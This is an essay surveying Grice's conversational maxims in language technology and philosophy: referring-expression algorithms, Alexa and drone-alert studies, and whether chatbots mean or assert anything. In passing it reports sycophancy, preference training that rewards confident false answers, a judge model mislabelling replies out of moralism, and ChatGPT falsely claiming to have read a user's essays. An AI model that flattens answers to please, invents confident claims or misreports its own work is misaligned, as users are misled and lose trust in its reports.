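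No system can block every false conclusion a listener might draw, so Joshi and colleagues required theirs to block only those it can check against the information it has looked up to answer the question. This keeps the computation manageable, but the limit is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a customer asks whether her bank has sent her new card, and the bank has sent it to her old address. If the program looked up only the date of posting, the rule lets it answer "Yes," even though she may then wrongly conclude that the card is coming to her current address.

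### Describing an object

The most exact use of the maxims is in the small task of picking out one object among several. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, begin with a room that contains one table. A listener who hears "Sit by the brown wooden table" may wonder why the colour and the wood matter. "Sit by the newly painted table" also tells her more than she needs to find the table, but the speaker wants her to infer that she should keep her elbows off it.

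When a system only has to identify an object, the maxims give fairly definite rules. The description must be true of the object and must exclude all the others. It should be short, and every part of it should exclude at least one other object. Dale and Reiter added a preference for everyday words, because "Look at the pit bull" hints at danger, unlike "Look at the dog."

The shortest description that works would satisfy all of this, and in 1989 Dale proposed that systems look for it. He and Reiter gave up that goal for two reasons. One was the amount of computation it required. A simple program tries each property alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and so on. With ten known properties and a shortest description that uses three, it may have to check 175 combinations. With fifty properties and a description that uses five, the number exceeds two million. The problem is NP-hard,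 which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

The other reason was that people don't do it. When experimenters show people a white bird, a black cup and a white cup and ask them to identify the bird, they generally say "the white bird", although "the bird" would be enough. Eye-tracking experiments found that speakers start talking before they have looked at everything. A speaker may say "white" to exclude the black cup, then notice the white cup and add "bird", when it is too late to take back "white".

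Dale and Reiter's Incremental Algorithm works in much the same way. The designer lists the kinds of property in a fixed order, starting with those that people prefer to use. The program goes down the list once:

1. If a property excludes at least one of the remaining objects, the program adds it to the description and crosses off the objects it excludes.
2. If the property excludes none of them, the program skips it.
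3. When only the intended object is left, the program stops, and adds a noun if the description doesn't have one yet.

It never removes a property it has already added. Suppose it has to describe animal A in this group, and the order is type, colour, size.

| Animal | Type | Colour | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | chihuahua | black | small |
| B | chihuahua | white | large |
| C | Siamese cat | black | small |

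The program starts with the everyday word "dog", which excludes C. "Chihuahua" would exclude nothing more, so it keeps "dog". It then tries colour, and "black" excludes B. Only the intended dog is left, so the result is "the black dog". If size came before colour on the list, the result would have been "the small dog".

Both descriptions happen to be as short as possible. For the bird and the two cups, a list that starts with colour gives a longer description. "White" excludes the black cup, "bird" excludes the white cup, and the program produces "the white bird", as people do. If type comes first, "bird" excludes both cups and the program stops there. Designers therefore have to find a good order by studying each setting. Dale and Reiter looked at a transcript of two people assembling garden furniture, in which one often had to explain to the other that the "lag screw" in the written instructions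 meant the long screw.

A machine may not need to copy speakers' habits as long as hearers understand it, and Dale and Reiter accepted that a system could in principle be more concise than people are. But they suspected that hearers look for a hidden meaning when a speaker says something unexpected, whether or not it is longer than necessary. If so, "the white bird" is harmless because people normally talk that way. They had no experiment to confirm this, and the evidence about speakers came from laboratory studies using simple pictures, where people may assume that every visible property is there for a reason. Still, their suspicion fits Grice's doubts about whether he needed a maxim against saying too much.

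### From algorithms to checklists

Most later work used the maxims more loosely. Krause and Vossen (2024), in *The Gricean Maxims in NLP*, searched for research on language technology that did more than mention the maxims in passing, and found 78 papers published between 1990 and 2024. They classified nearly half as work on interactive systems such as chatbots and about a quarter as work on generating text. Only four were classified as work on understanding language, though some of the others also test comprehension. Engineers have found the maxims more useful for guiding what a system says than for explaining how hearers work out what a speaker means, which was Grice's purpose.

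Researchers have used the maxims in several ways. The designers of a weather-forecasting program used them to decide which trends a summary should mention. Others had human judges grade reports and chatbots against them. A text generator from 2018 combined a language model with scoring programs inspired by the maxims, and users preferred its output to that of competing systems. One of the few projects on understanding, from 2011, used the maxims to interpret text. It learned general rules from news articles by assuming that journalists leave out what their readers can work out.

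Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, proposed maxims for conversations between people and language models. They kept Grice's four headings and added benevolence and transparency. Benevolence requires that a response not be rude, insensitive or harmful, and not go along with harmful or unethical requests. Transparency requires a speaker to be open about what it doesn't know, what it can't do and what it won't discuss.

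Benevolence is a different kind of rule from Grice's. His maxims explain how people can mean more than they say, whereas an assistant that refuses to help someone sabotage a car is declining to cooperate. Transparency is closer to Grice. Admitting ignorance follows from his rule against saying things without adequate evidence, and openly refusing is what he called opting out, as opposed to quietly violating a maxim. The longer list makes sense for developers who want to find faults in an assistant, but it adds little to the theory.

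Miehling and colleagues also tested whether models could apply the list. Three models, the largest being Llama 3 70B, labelled 1,000 conversations for violations of twelve requirements, and the researchers labelled 50 by hand for comparison. In one conversation, a user asks which wires to cut to mess with an engine, and the assistant tells him. Llama marked this answer as off topic, on the grounds that the assistant should not explain how to damage a car. The answer may well be harmful, but it is on topic. Miehling and colleagues concluded that training models to avoid harm had made them moralistic about everything else too. The models are old and the hand-labelled sample is small, but the mistake matters because developers often use one model to judge another's replies.

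### Answers that judges prefer

Developers train assistants to produce the replies that judges prefer, and judges don't care equally about all the maxims. Miehling and colleagues trace the wordiness of language models to the scoring model that often stands in for human judges during training. That model only approximates the judges' preferences, and if it scores expert-sounding answers too highly, the assistant can raise its score by adding words that no reader wanted. Doing so breaks Grice's maxim against giving too much information.

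They also cite growing evidence that instruction tuning makes models more likely to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses, a tendency known as sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant confirms the kind of false assumption that Kaplan's program corrected.

Sometimes a speaker can't be both informative and truthful. In Grice's example of the friend in the South of France, the speaker keeps to the truth and gives less information. Preference training can instead push a model towards informative but false answers. When Google trained its early chatbot LaMDA, human raters often marked down "I don't know" as an answer to a question about the chatbot's favourite island. A model that names an island will do better with such raters, although it has no favourite and the best answer is probably to say so. The judges in Jurafsky and Martin's ketchup example similarly preferred a longer, false answer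 to a bare "Yes".

Developers tried to make up for this with phrases such as "As an AI language model", which annoyed users who wanted a straight answer. Most of this evidence concerns models from 2024 or earlier, so it is a better guide to how the conflict arises than to how often current assistants go wrong. But the GPT-5.4 agent that Wen and colleagues tested in 2026 still tended to answer incomplete questions without mentioning the gap.

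### What Alexa's users minded

Users may not judge a machine by the standards they apply to people. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (Panfili, Duman and colleagues, 2021) studied 23 regular users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. In a laboratory at Amazon, where most of the researchers worked, the participants tried a series of tasks, rated Alexa's responses from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. The researchers then reviewed 2,279 exchanges and marked those in which Alexa might have broken a maxim.

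| Maxim | Possible violations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 471 | 2.86 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

The paper also gives the first count as 428. One participant asked what language people speak in Monte Carlo, and the device gave information about a place in Portugal. Low ratings for such replies are weak evidence that people apply Grice's maxims, since anyone would rate a device poorly for answering the wrong question.

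On Quantity, one participant asked about different kinds of bananas, heard only about red ones, and rated the answer 2, explaining that three or four kinds would have been better. When Alexa recommended restaurants in Paris and gave their distance from Seattle as 4,997.6 miles, the listener rated the answer 4 and didn't mention the decimal. Panfili and colleagues suggest that people saw Alexa as a way to access the internet, and so expected more detail than a person would give.

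Untrue answers received the highest ratings. A participant who didn't know that Mordor is a fictional country asked for the weather there. Alexa misheard the name and described the weather in Vidor, Texas, and the participant gave the answer a 5. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they illustrate a weakness of any training that depends on ratings. People often can't tell that an answer is false, though they can tell at once when it is off the point or too short.

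One participant drew an inference much like those Grice described. She asked Alexa three times who had hit the most home runs for the Seattle Mariners, and it never told her. She began to think the statistic might not exist, in effect assuming that Alexa would have given her the answer if there was one. Joshi's rule is meant to prevent such conclusions, and a reply such as "I can't look up team records" would have prevented this one.

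Participants interrupted Alexa freely but disliked it when Alexa interrupted them. One had said only "set a timer for" when Alexa cut in to ask how long. Some also disliked unrequested tips. Panfili and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis, a further maxim called Priority, under which the human's turn comes first. Testing it requires a comparison with human partners, since people also tend to dislike being interrupted by each other.

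### Alerts that leave something out

Dale and Reiter's program decides how much to say based on the objects in view. A system could also leave out what a particular listener already knows. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, tested whether people under time pressure can follow a machine that does this.

Their 114 participants supervised four simulated drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Before each scene of about 17 seconds, they received a briefing on either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. A voice assistant then announced problems as they arose, but there was never enough time to announce them all.

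For 56 people, the assistant announced problems in full ("drone 3, battery low") in the order they occurred, until its speaking time ran out. For the other 58, a planner used a version of the Rational Speech Act model to estimate what the listener knew. If the briefing had mentioned drone 3's battery, the planner might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce another problem.

People responded correctly to 95.3% of the planner's shortened alerts and 97.9% of its full ones. They clicked about half a second sooner after the start of a shortened alert, because it took 1.7 seconds to say instead of 2.8. After a shortened alert ended, they took about 0.6 seconds longer to click than after a full one, presumably because they had to work out which drone it referred to.

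The scoring slightly overstates how well people did with the shortened alerts, because "Battery low" might fit two drones and a click on either counted as correct. When an alert fitted two critical problems, people found both 70% of the time. They caught 97.3% of individual problems with full alerts, but between 72.7% and 88.8% with shortened ones, depending on how many problems the alert covered.

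The numbers were also on the screen throughout, so a participant who heard "battery low" could look for the low battery. Das and colleagues found that, among the numbers an alert could refer to, the odds of a first click were 58% higher for one the participant had already expected to become critical, after allowing for its displayed value. So participants did use what they knew, though probably not every time.

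The planner's users caught more problems overall, 85.8% compared with 78.5%. Well-briefed listeners gained the least, although the model behind the planner had predicted they would gain the most because they can fill in the most for themselves.

| Briefing covered | Planner | Full alerts only | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of problems | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 |
| 30% of problems | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 |

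The gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The planner's choice of problems likely explains the pattern. The planner announced 94% of the problems missing from the briefing, compared with 38% for the other assistant, which used much of its speaking time on things people already knew. By the later part of a scene, the other assistant had run out of speaking time and announced none of the new problems, while the planner announced 83%. Badly briefed people depended most on such announcements.

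Das and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of shorter wording from that of better selection and timing. An assistant that always spoke in full but skipped whatever the briefing had covered might have done nearly as well. The experimenters also gave the planner an accurate record of each briefing, which no real system would have. A system that wrongly assumed its listener knew about drone 3 would leave out information she needed.

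Participants did not find the shortened alerts more demanding or frustrating, and they rated the planner helpful in 93% of scenes, compared with 84% for the other assistant. One participant enjoyed supplying the missing part, while another felt the partial answers slowed things down.

### When the speaker is ChatGPT

An earlier experiment suggests that people put less effort into interpreting a machine. In *Capable but not cooperative?*, Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024) gave 40 people a puzzle like Frank and Goodman's game with coloured shapes. The screen might show a red square, a red circle and a third object that isn't red, with the message "red". Participants knew the sender could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". A sender who meant the circle could have said "circle", so "red" probably means the square. Participants divided 100 points among the objects to show what they thought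 the sender meant.

Mayn and colleagues told all participants that ChatGPT had written the messages. Participants gave the square 60.4 points on average, while a listener who ignored the sender's other options would give it about 50. In a previous experiment with the same puzzle, people gave the square 70.8 points when the supposed sender was an adult and 56.8 when it was a four-year-old child. Yet participants afterwards rated the likelihood that ChatGPT could do the necessary reasoning at an average of 4.05 out of 5.

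Participants may have thought that ChatGPT could choose the most helpful word but not expected it to. That would be a serious obstacle for any machine that relies on implicature, because Grice's hearer has to presume that the speaker is cooperating, not just able to. Mayn and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation. Half of the participants described their answers as a guess between the two red objects, so many may not have solved the puzzle themselves before the questionnaire explained the solution and asked whether ChatGPT could find it. The figures for the adult and the child also come from an earlier experiment, so some of the difference may be due to the different participants.

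Das and colleagues suggest that their own participants were more willing because the drone task presented the assistant as a partner with the same briefing and mission. A 2023 study that Mayn and colleagues cite supports this. People took less account of a computer's point of view than of a person's, but the difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the computer shared the participants' goal.

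The two tasks also require different inferences. To solve the puzzle, a listener has to ask why the sender chose "red" when "circle" was available. To understand "battery low", she needs only the literal meaning of the words and her memory of the briefing. Even the literal listener in the Rational Speech Act model, which doesn't reason about the speaker, could do this. So the drone experiment shows that people will complete a machine's message from what they already know, but not that they read anything into its choice of words.

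Neither experiment randomly assigned people to hear the same message from a person or a machine. A bank could run such an experiment with customers who ask whether their debit and credit cards will work abroad. If a human clerk replies, "Your debit card will," customers would normally conclude that the credit card won't. If they don't draw the same conclusion when a machine gives that reply, the assistant will have to say that the credit card won't work.

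## Whether a language model can mean something or perform a speech act

A customer who takes "Your debit card will" to imply that her credit card won't has drawn a conclusion about what somebody meant. If a machine produced the reply, perhaps nobody meant anything. The argument for that view is short:

1. To mean something by an utterance, a speaker must have a communicative intention.
2. Language models have no communicative intentions.
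3. So language models mean nothing by the sentences they produce.

The first premise is Grice's account of speaker meaning. The conclusion concerns the model as a speaker and leaves open whether its sentences mean anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further and argue that a model's sentences need the right kinds of intentions behind them to have even their literal meanings. If they are right, a chatbot that produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has not produced a true sentence, because its output has no meaning.

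### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) give the best-known illustration in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. He knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will reply to anything A sends. One day he feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

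The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, but the octopus can't help her.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. They conclude that the octopus can't learn this relation, however long he listens, because he has access only to the expressions. A found his replies meaningful because she read meaning into them, much as ELIZA's users did with its replies.

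Part of the argument is a prediction that a system trained only on text will fail when the conversation turns to practical matters. Bender and Koller typed the message about the bear into GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, objects that GPT-2's output can't support the same conclusion about later models. He is right, since a current assistant can give sensible advice about bears. Developers also train current assistants on people's preferences and on problems with checkable answers, whereas the argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. But the claim that the octopus doesn't know what the words mean doesn't depend on how well the octopus replies.

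The octopus is a poor illustration of the second premise because he has intentions. He wants company, and he wants A to take him for B, much as Searle's captured soldier recited a line about lemon trees to pass for a German officer. But the octopus does not know what "coconut" stands for. A model might know that and still have no intentions, so the second premise needs its own argument.

### Words that nobody meant

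In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same words. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

Suppose all Luke knows about Peano comes from one mistaken sentence he read, and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to the man, but neither experience nor accurate beliefs can explain why. Externalist philosophers explain it by the word's history. Luke got "Peano" from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. Speakers also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it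 a beech.

A model trained on the sentence Luke read is linked to the same history, and the octopus's "coconut" comes from people who have handled coconuts. Lack of contact with the world therefore doesn't prevent a model from using words that refer to it. Mandelkern and Linzen think reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community whose words it uses, but they don't claim to settle whether it does. They allow that membership may require a "lightweight" intention to use words as the community does, which we readily attribute to children. Luke has this intention and ants don't, but it is hard to say whether models do. If such an intention is necessary, a weaker version of the first premise applies even to words.

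Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, deny that words need any intention behind them. They point out that someone trying to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", and so use the word "bat" without intending to. In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child and accidentally sends it to a nurse. A nurse who tests a patient at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. In Stone and Stojnić's view, a sentence gets its meaning from the conventions and history of its words and its place in the conversation, whether a person or a chatbot produces it. Their examples show that words can depart from what the speaker intended, but they are weaker evidence that words need no intentions at all, since both speakers were trying to say something.

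The question of meaning also arises for program outputs that aren't sentences. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) describes a bank's neural network that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her some 150,000 connections between the network's units, but she wouldn't find the answer in them. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking outside the network, at facts such as its training on scores that human assessors had given to earlier applicants.

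Grice suggested that a thing meant something if somebody meant something by it, but he noticed a case that didn't seem to fit. A traffic light's change to red means that the traffic is to stop, yet it would be very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the city government, meant this by the change. Grice added that there still seems to be some reference to somebody's intentions.

An assistant's reply may be like a red traffic light, in that its meaning depends on people's intentions although nobody meant it on that occasion. But the people who set up traffic lights decided what red would tell drivers, whereas Stone and Stojnić point out that no designer decides what a chatbot will tell a particular user. The reply's words got their meanings mostly from the intentions of other English speakers, who weren't thinking of this reply.

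These arguments do not refute the first premise as a claim about speakers. They make it plausible that a model's sentences can be true or false even if the model means nothing by them. Mandelkern and Linzen, like Stone and Stojnić, set aside the question of what the model itself means.

A theory of speech acts based on commitment avoids the premise because it doesn't define assertion by intention. Cappelen and Dever quote a version from John MacFarlane, in which someone who asserts something commits herself to withdrawing it if it is shown to be untrue. Chatbots do withdraw claims, as in a 2025 conversation that Stone and Stojnić describe, in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT assured her that it was reading every word and praised lines she hadn't written. When she objected, it admitted that it had not been able to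 open one essay, but implied that it had read others, which was also false.

A chatbot that takes back a statement in one conversation may well repeat it in another, whereas a clerk should not repeat a withdrawn statement to the next customer. It is therefore hard to see the chatbot's withdrawal as keeping a commitment of the model's. Cappelen and Dever leave open whether such systems can follow the norms of assertion, partly because Cappelen doubts that assertion is a real category.

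### Whether models have intentions

Stone and Stojnić give three reasons for accepting the second premise. First, training rewards pieces of text, and not necessarily getting a particular message across. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it's P. A sycophantic system might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, because its training favoured the word "yes". Second, someone who intends to do something has settled on it and stopped considering alternatives, whereas a system that picks the output with the best expected score need not have settled on anything. Third, the scores reflect what raters liked, not what the present user believes, let alone what he comes to believe by recognising an intention.

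The first and third reasons concern how developers train the system, which doesn't settle what goals it ends up with. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people intend to do many things other than reproducing, such as posting letters and learning the violin.

The second reason can be tested if we define an intention by its function, as a state that, among other things, lasts until the agent succeeds or gives up and guides what she does in the meantime. Cohen and Levesque's logic of intention describes a state of roughly this kind. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a modest example in one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When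 the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

The model had therefore chosen a word in advance and picked earlier words to lead up to it. But a plan to end a line with "rabbit" is not an intention to affect a reader, let alone to do so by being understood. To find evidence of such an intention, researchers would have to vary what the reader believes. If a customer misunderstands an answer, a system that was trying to tell her something should try again in different words and stop once she has understood. It should also treat telling her something differently from leaving it for her to find.

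Even a model that passed such tests might only be imitating people who have intentions, since it learned from their writing. Mandelkern and Linzen mention the suggestion that models learn to represent communicative intentions because this helps to predict the next word. But a model could represent an intention without having it, just as a novelist can work out what a swindler would write to a rich widow without wanting her money. This is a good objection as long as the model only produces text. It is weaker when the represented goal also controls what the system does, as it would be if the novelist posted the letter and banked the widow's cheque.

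Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the second premise. They hold that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that philosophers should not start from the low-level details of the computation. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention would be if ChatGPT has one. Mandelkern and Linzen list things that intending might require, such as consciousness or goals of one's own, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than ordinary speakers. Grice's defenders faced a similar problem with one-year-olds, and if a definition is relaxed to include a child who points at a biscuit tin, a machine can meet it more easily too. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace such disputes to deep disagreements about what language and cognition are, and if they are right, better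 test scores won't settle the disputes.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe it" may well be true, since it often rains without the speaker believing it, but that the speaker can't sensibly assert it. The usual explanation is that speakers present themselves as believing what they assert. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is only reading the sentence aloud.

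In *Assertion and Belief* (October 2026), Zheng, Cao and colleagues used Moore's paradox to test whether models understand what assertion requires of a speaker. They gave twelve models 200 sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," attributed to a person called Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ("but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("but it isn't"), as people do. Rewording the sentences mostly made no difference.

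In the next scene, a teacher asks each pupil to read out the line on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet says that the side gate is closed, and she reads this out and adds that she doesn't believe it. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they didn't. When Robin instead said, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that," which was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without it. Most of the models evidently distinguished reading a sentence aloud from asserting it.

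Zheng and colleagues then tested whether these judgements came from reasoning about the speaker, as the Rational Speech Act model requires. They described twelve situations and asked the models what Robin would say in each. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked which situation she was in. In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes her believe it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say the gate was not closed, and ruled out the paradoxical sentence. But when given that sentence, the same models judged that she could well be in this situation. With reasoning switched on, such mismatches occurred in 27% to 58% of the cases where they were possible, depending on the model family.

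The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. When the sentence had no context, the models rejected it by citing a rule in 70% of the traces, often naming Moore's paradox. None of them contained an argument from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned that such sentences are odd, but don't work this out from the requirements a speaker must meet to assert something.

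The mismatch is weaker evidence for this than it looks. To allow for noise in the ratings, the researchers treated a sentence as impossible for the speaker if its probability fell clearly below a threshold of 4% to 15%, depending on the model. Suppose the threshold is 10%, and Robin would say the paradoxical sentence 5% of the time in the situation with the misleading feeling and never in any other. The test would count the sentence as impossible in that situation, but a listener who reasoned perfectly about Robin would be certain she was in it, because she would never say the sentence otherwise. Some of the mismatches may therefore reflect good reasoning. The models were also fairly small, apart from Claude Haiku 5.5, whose size is undisclosed, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

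The experiment concerns Robin's assertions, not the model's own. If a bank's assistant wrote, "Your card will work tomorrow, but I don't believe that it will," a customer would probably find this as absurd as if a clerk had written it. She would be treating the assistant, unlike a pupil filling in a worksheet, as vouching for what it writes, but her reaction doesn't show that it can vouch for anything.

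### An argument for leaving Grice out

Gvoždiak argues that Grice's theory is the wrong framework for language models. The theory assumes rational people who cooperate and care about truth, whereas a model's output depends on "word occurrence probability, not truth", a phrase he quotes from the philosopher Emma Borg. He prefers probabilistic theories, especially the Rational Speech Act model, which work with degrees and so suit systems that calculate with probabilities.

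Gvoždiak's argument is a fair warning against assuming that a language model which gets an implicature right has reasoned as Grice described. But the proposed replacement, the Rational Speech Act model, doesn't avoid the problem, because its speaker also aims at truth and Gvoždiak describes it as based on a cooperative and rationalist idea of communication. Both theories use probabilities if we take Grice's hearer to be looking for the most likely explanation, but these are probabilities that a speaker means something, whereas a language model computes the probability that a word comes next. The way a language model generates words also doesn't settle what standard its answers should meet, since a bank that offers its customers an assistant wants true answers however the assistant produces them.

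Gvoždiak also complains that researchers study the models and neglect the people who talk to them. Grice's theory is still useful for understanding those people. When the participant who asked Alexa about home runs got no answer, she began to suspect that the statistic didn't exist, much as the theory predicts. A theory of how she interprets a machine has to include her assumption that its replies have a purpose, even if that assumption is false.

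### Who speaks when an assistant speaks

Suppose a customer asks whether her bank charges for using a debit card in Norway. The bank's AI assistant replies, "No, there's no fee for that," but the bank then charges her 3%. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the reply had no meaning, so it was not false. That is hard to accept, because her complaint is that the reply was false.

The language model is one candidate for the speaker. If it has intentions in the functional sense, it may have asserted that there was no fee. But it can't take responsibility for the mistake. It has no money to refund, and if it corrects itself in this conversation, the next customer may still get the wrong answer. At the same time, it may be correctly telling a rival bank's customers that there is no fee, and writing dialogue for a dishonest banker in a novel.

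Perhaps the speaker is Penny, the character that the bank's instructions describe. When an actor playing a bank clerk announces that there is no fee, he tells the audience nothing about real fees. Some of what assistants write about themselves fits this pattern. ChatGPT wrote that it would judge Guinzburg's essays with an editor's eye for voice and structure, which would suit a fictional editor but was false of the program. But the bank's customer, unlike a theatre audience, asked about her own card, and the bank put Penny there to answer such questions. Penny also can't owe her £24, because Penny exists only in the bank's instructions and the model's output.

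The bank is a better candidate for some messages. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* considers automatic messages from Bank of America to a father and son who are both called Samuel. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind when a message goes out, but "Samuel" still refers to the right one because the bank and its clients share a standing intention that it should. Stone and Stojnić cite philosophers who hold that traditional text-generating programs can speak as proxies for the people who design and run them. This account works when the bank has written a template and decided when to send it. It doesn't work for the answer about Norway. No one at the bank chose that answer, and the bank would have wanted to prevent it, so the bank did not mean, in Grice's sense, that there was no fee.

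The bank can still be responsible for the reply, since it invited customers to rely on Penny's answers. On a commitment theory, that invitation might be enough to make the reply the bank's assertion. If a human clerk had given the same wrong answer, the clerk would have asserted it, and the bank would have had to put the mistake right. Replacing the clerk with a program should not free the bank from that duty. A tribunal in British Columbia took this view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

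The remaining possibility is that nobody asserted anything. When a station's departure board shows the wrong platform and passengers miss their train, the railway is responsible, although nobody told them to go there. The answer about Norway seems closest to this case, at least until there is better evidence that models have communicative intentions. The bank owes the customer £24 even though nobody meant the false sentence she received.

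She would have less protection with other systems. The developer of a general-purpose assistant invites people to ask it questions but usually warns them that the answers may be wrong, so the developer has committed itself to less than the bank has. If she had asked a free model running on her own laptop, nobody would have invited her to rely on the answer, and she would probably have to bear the loss herself.
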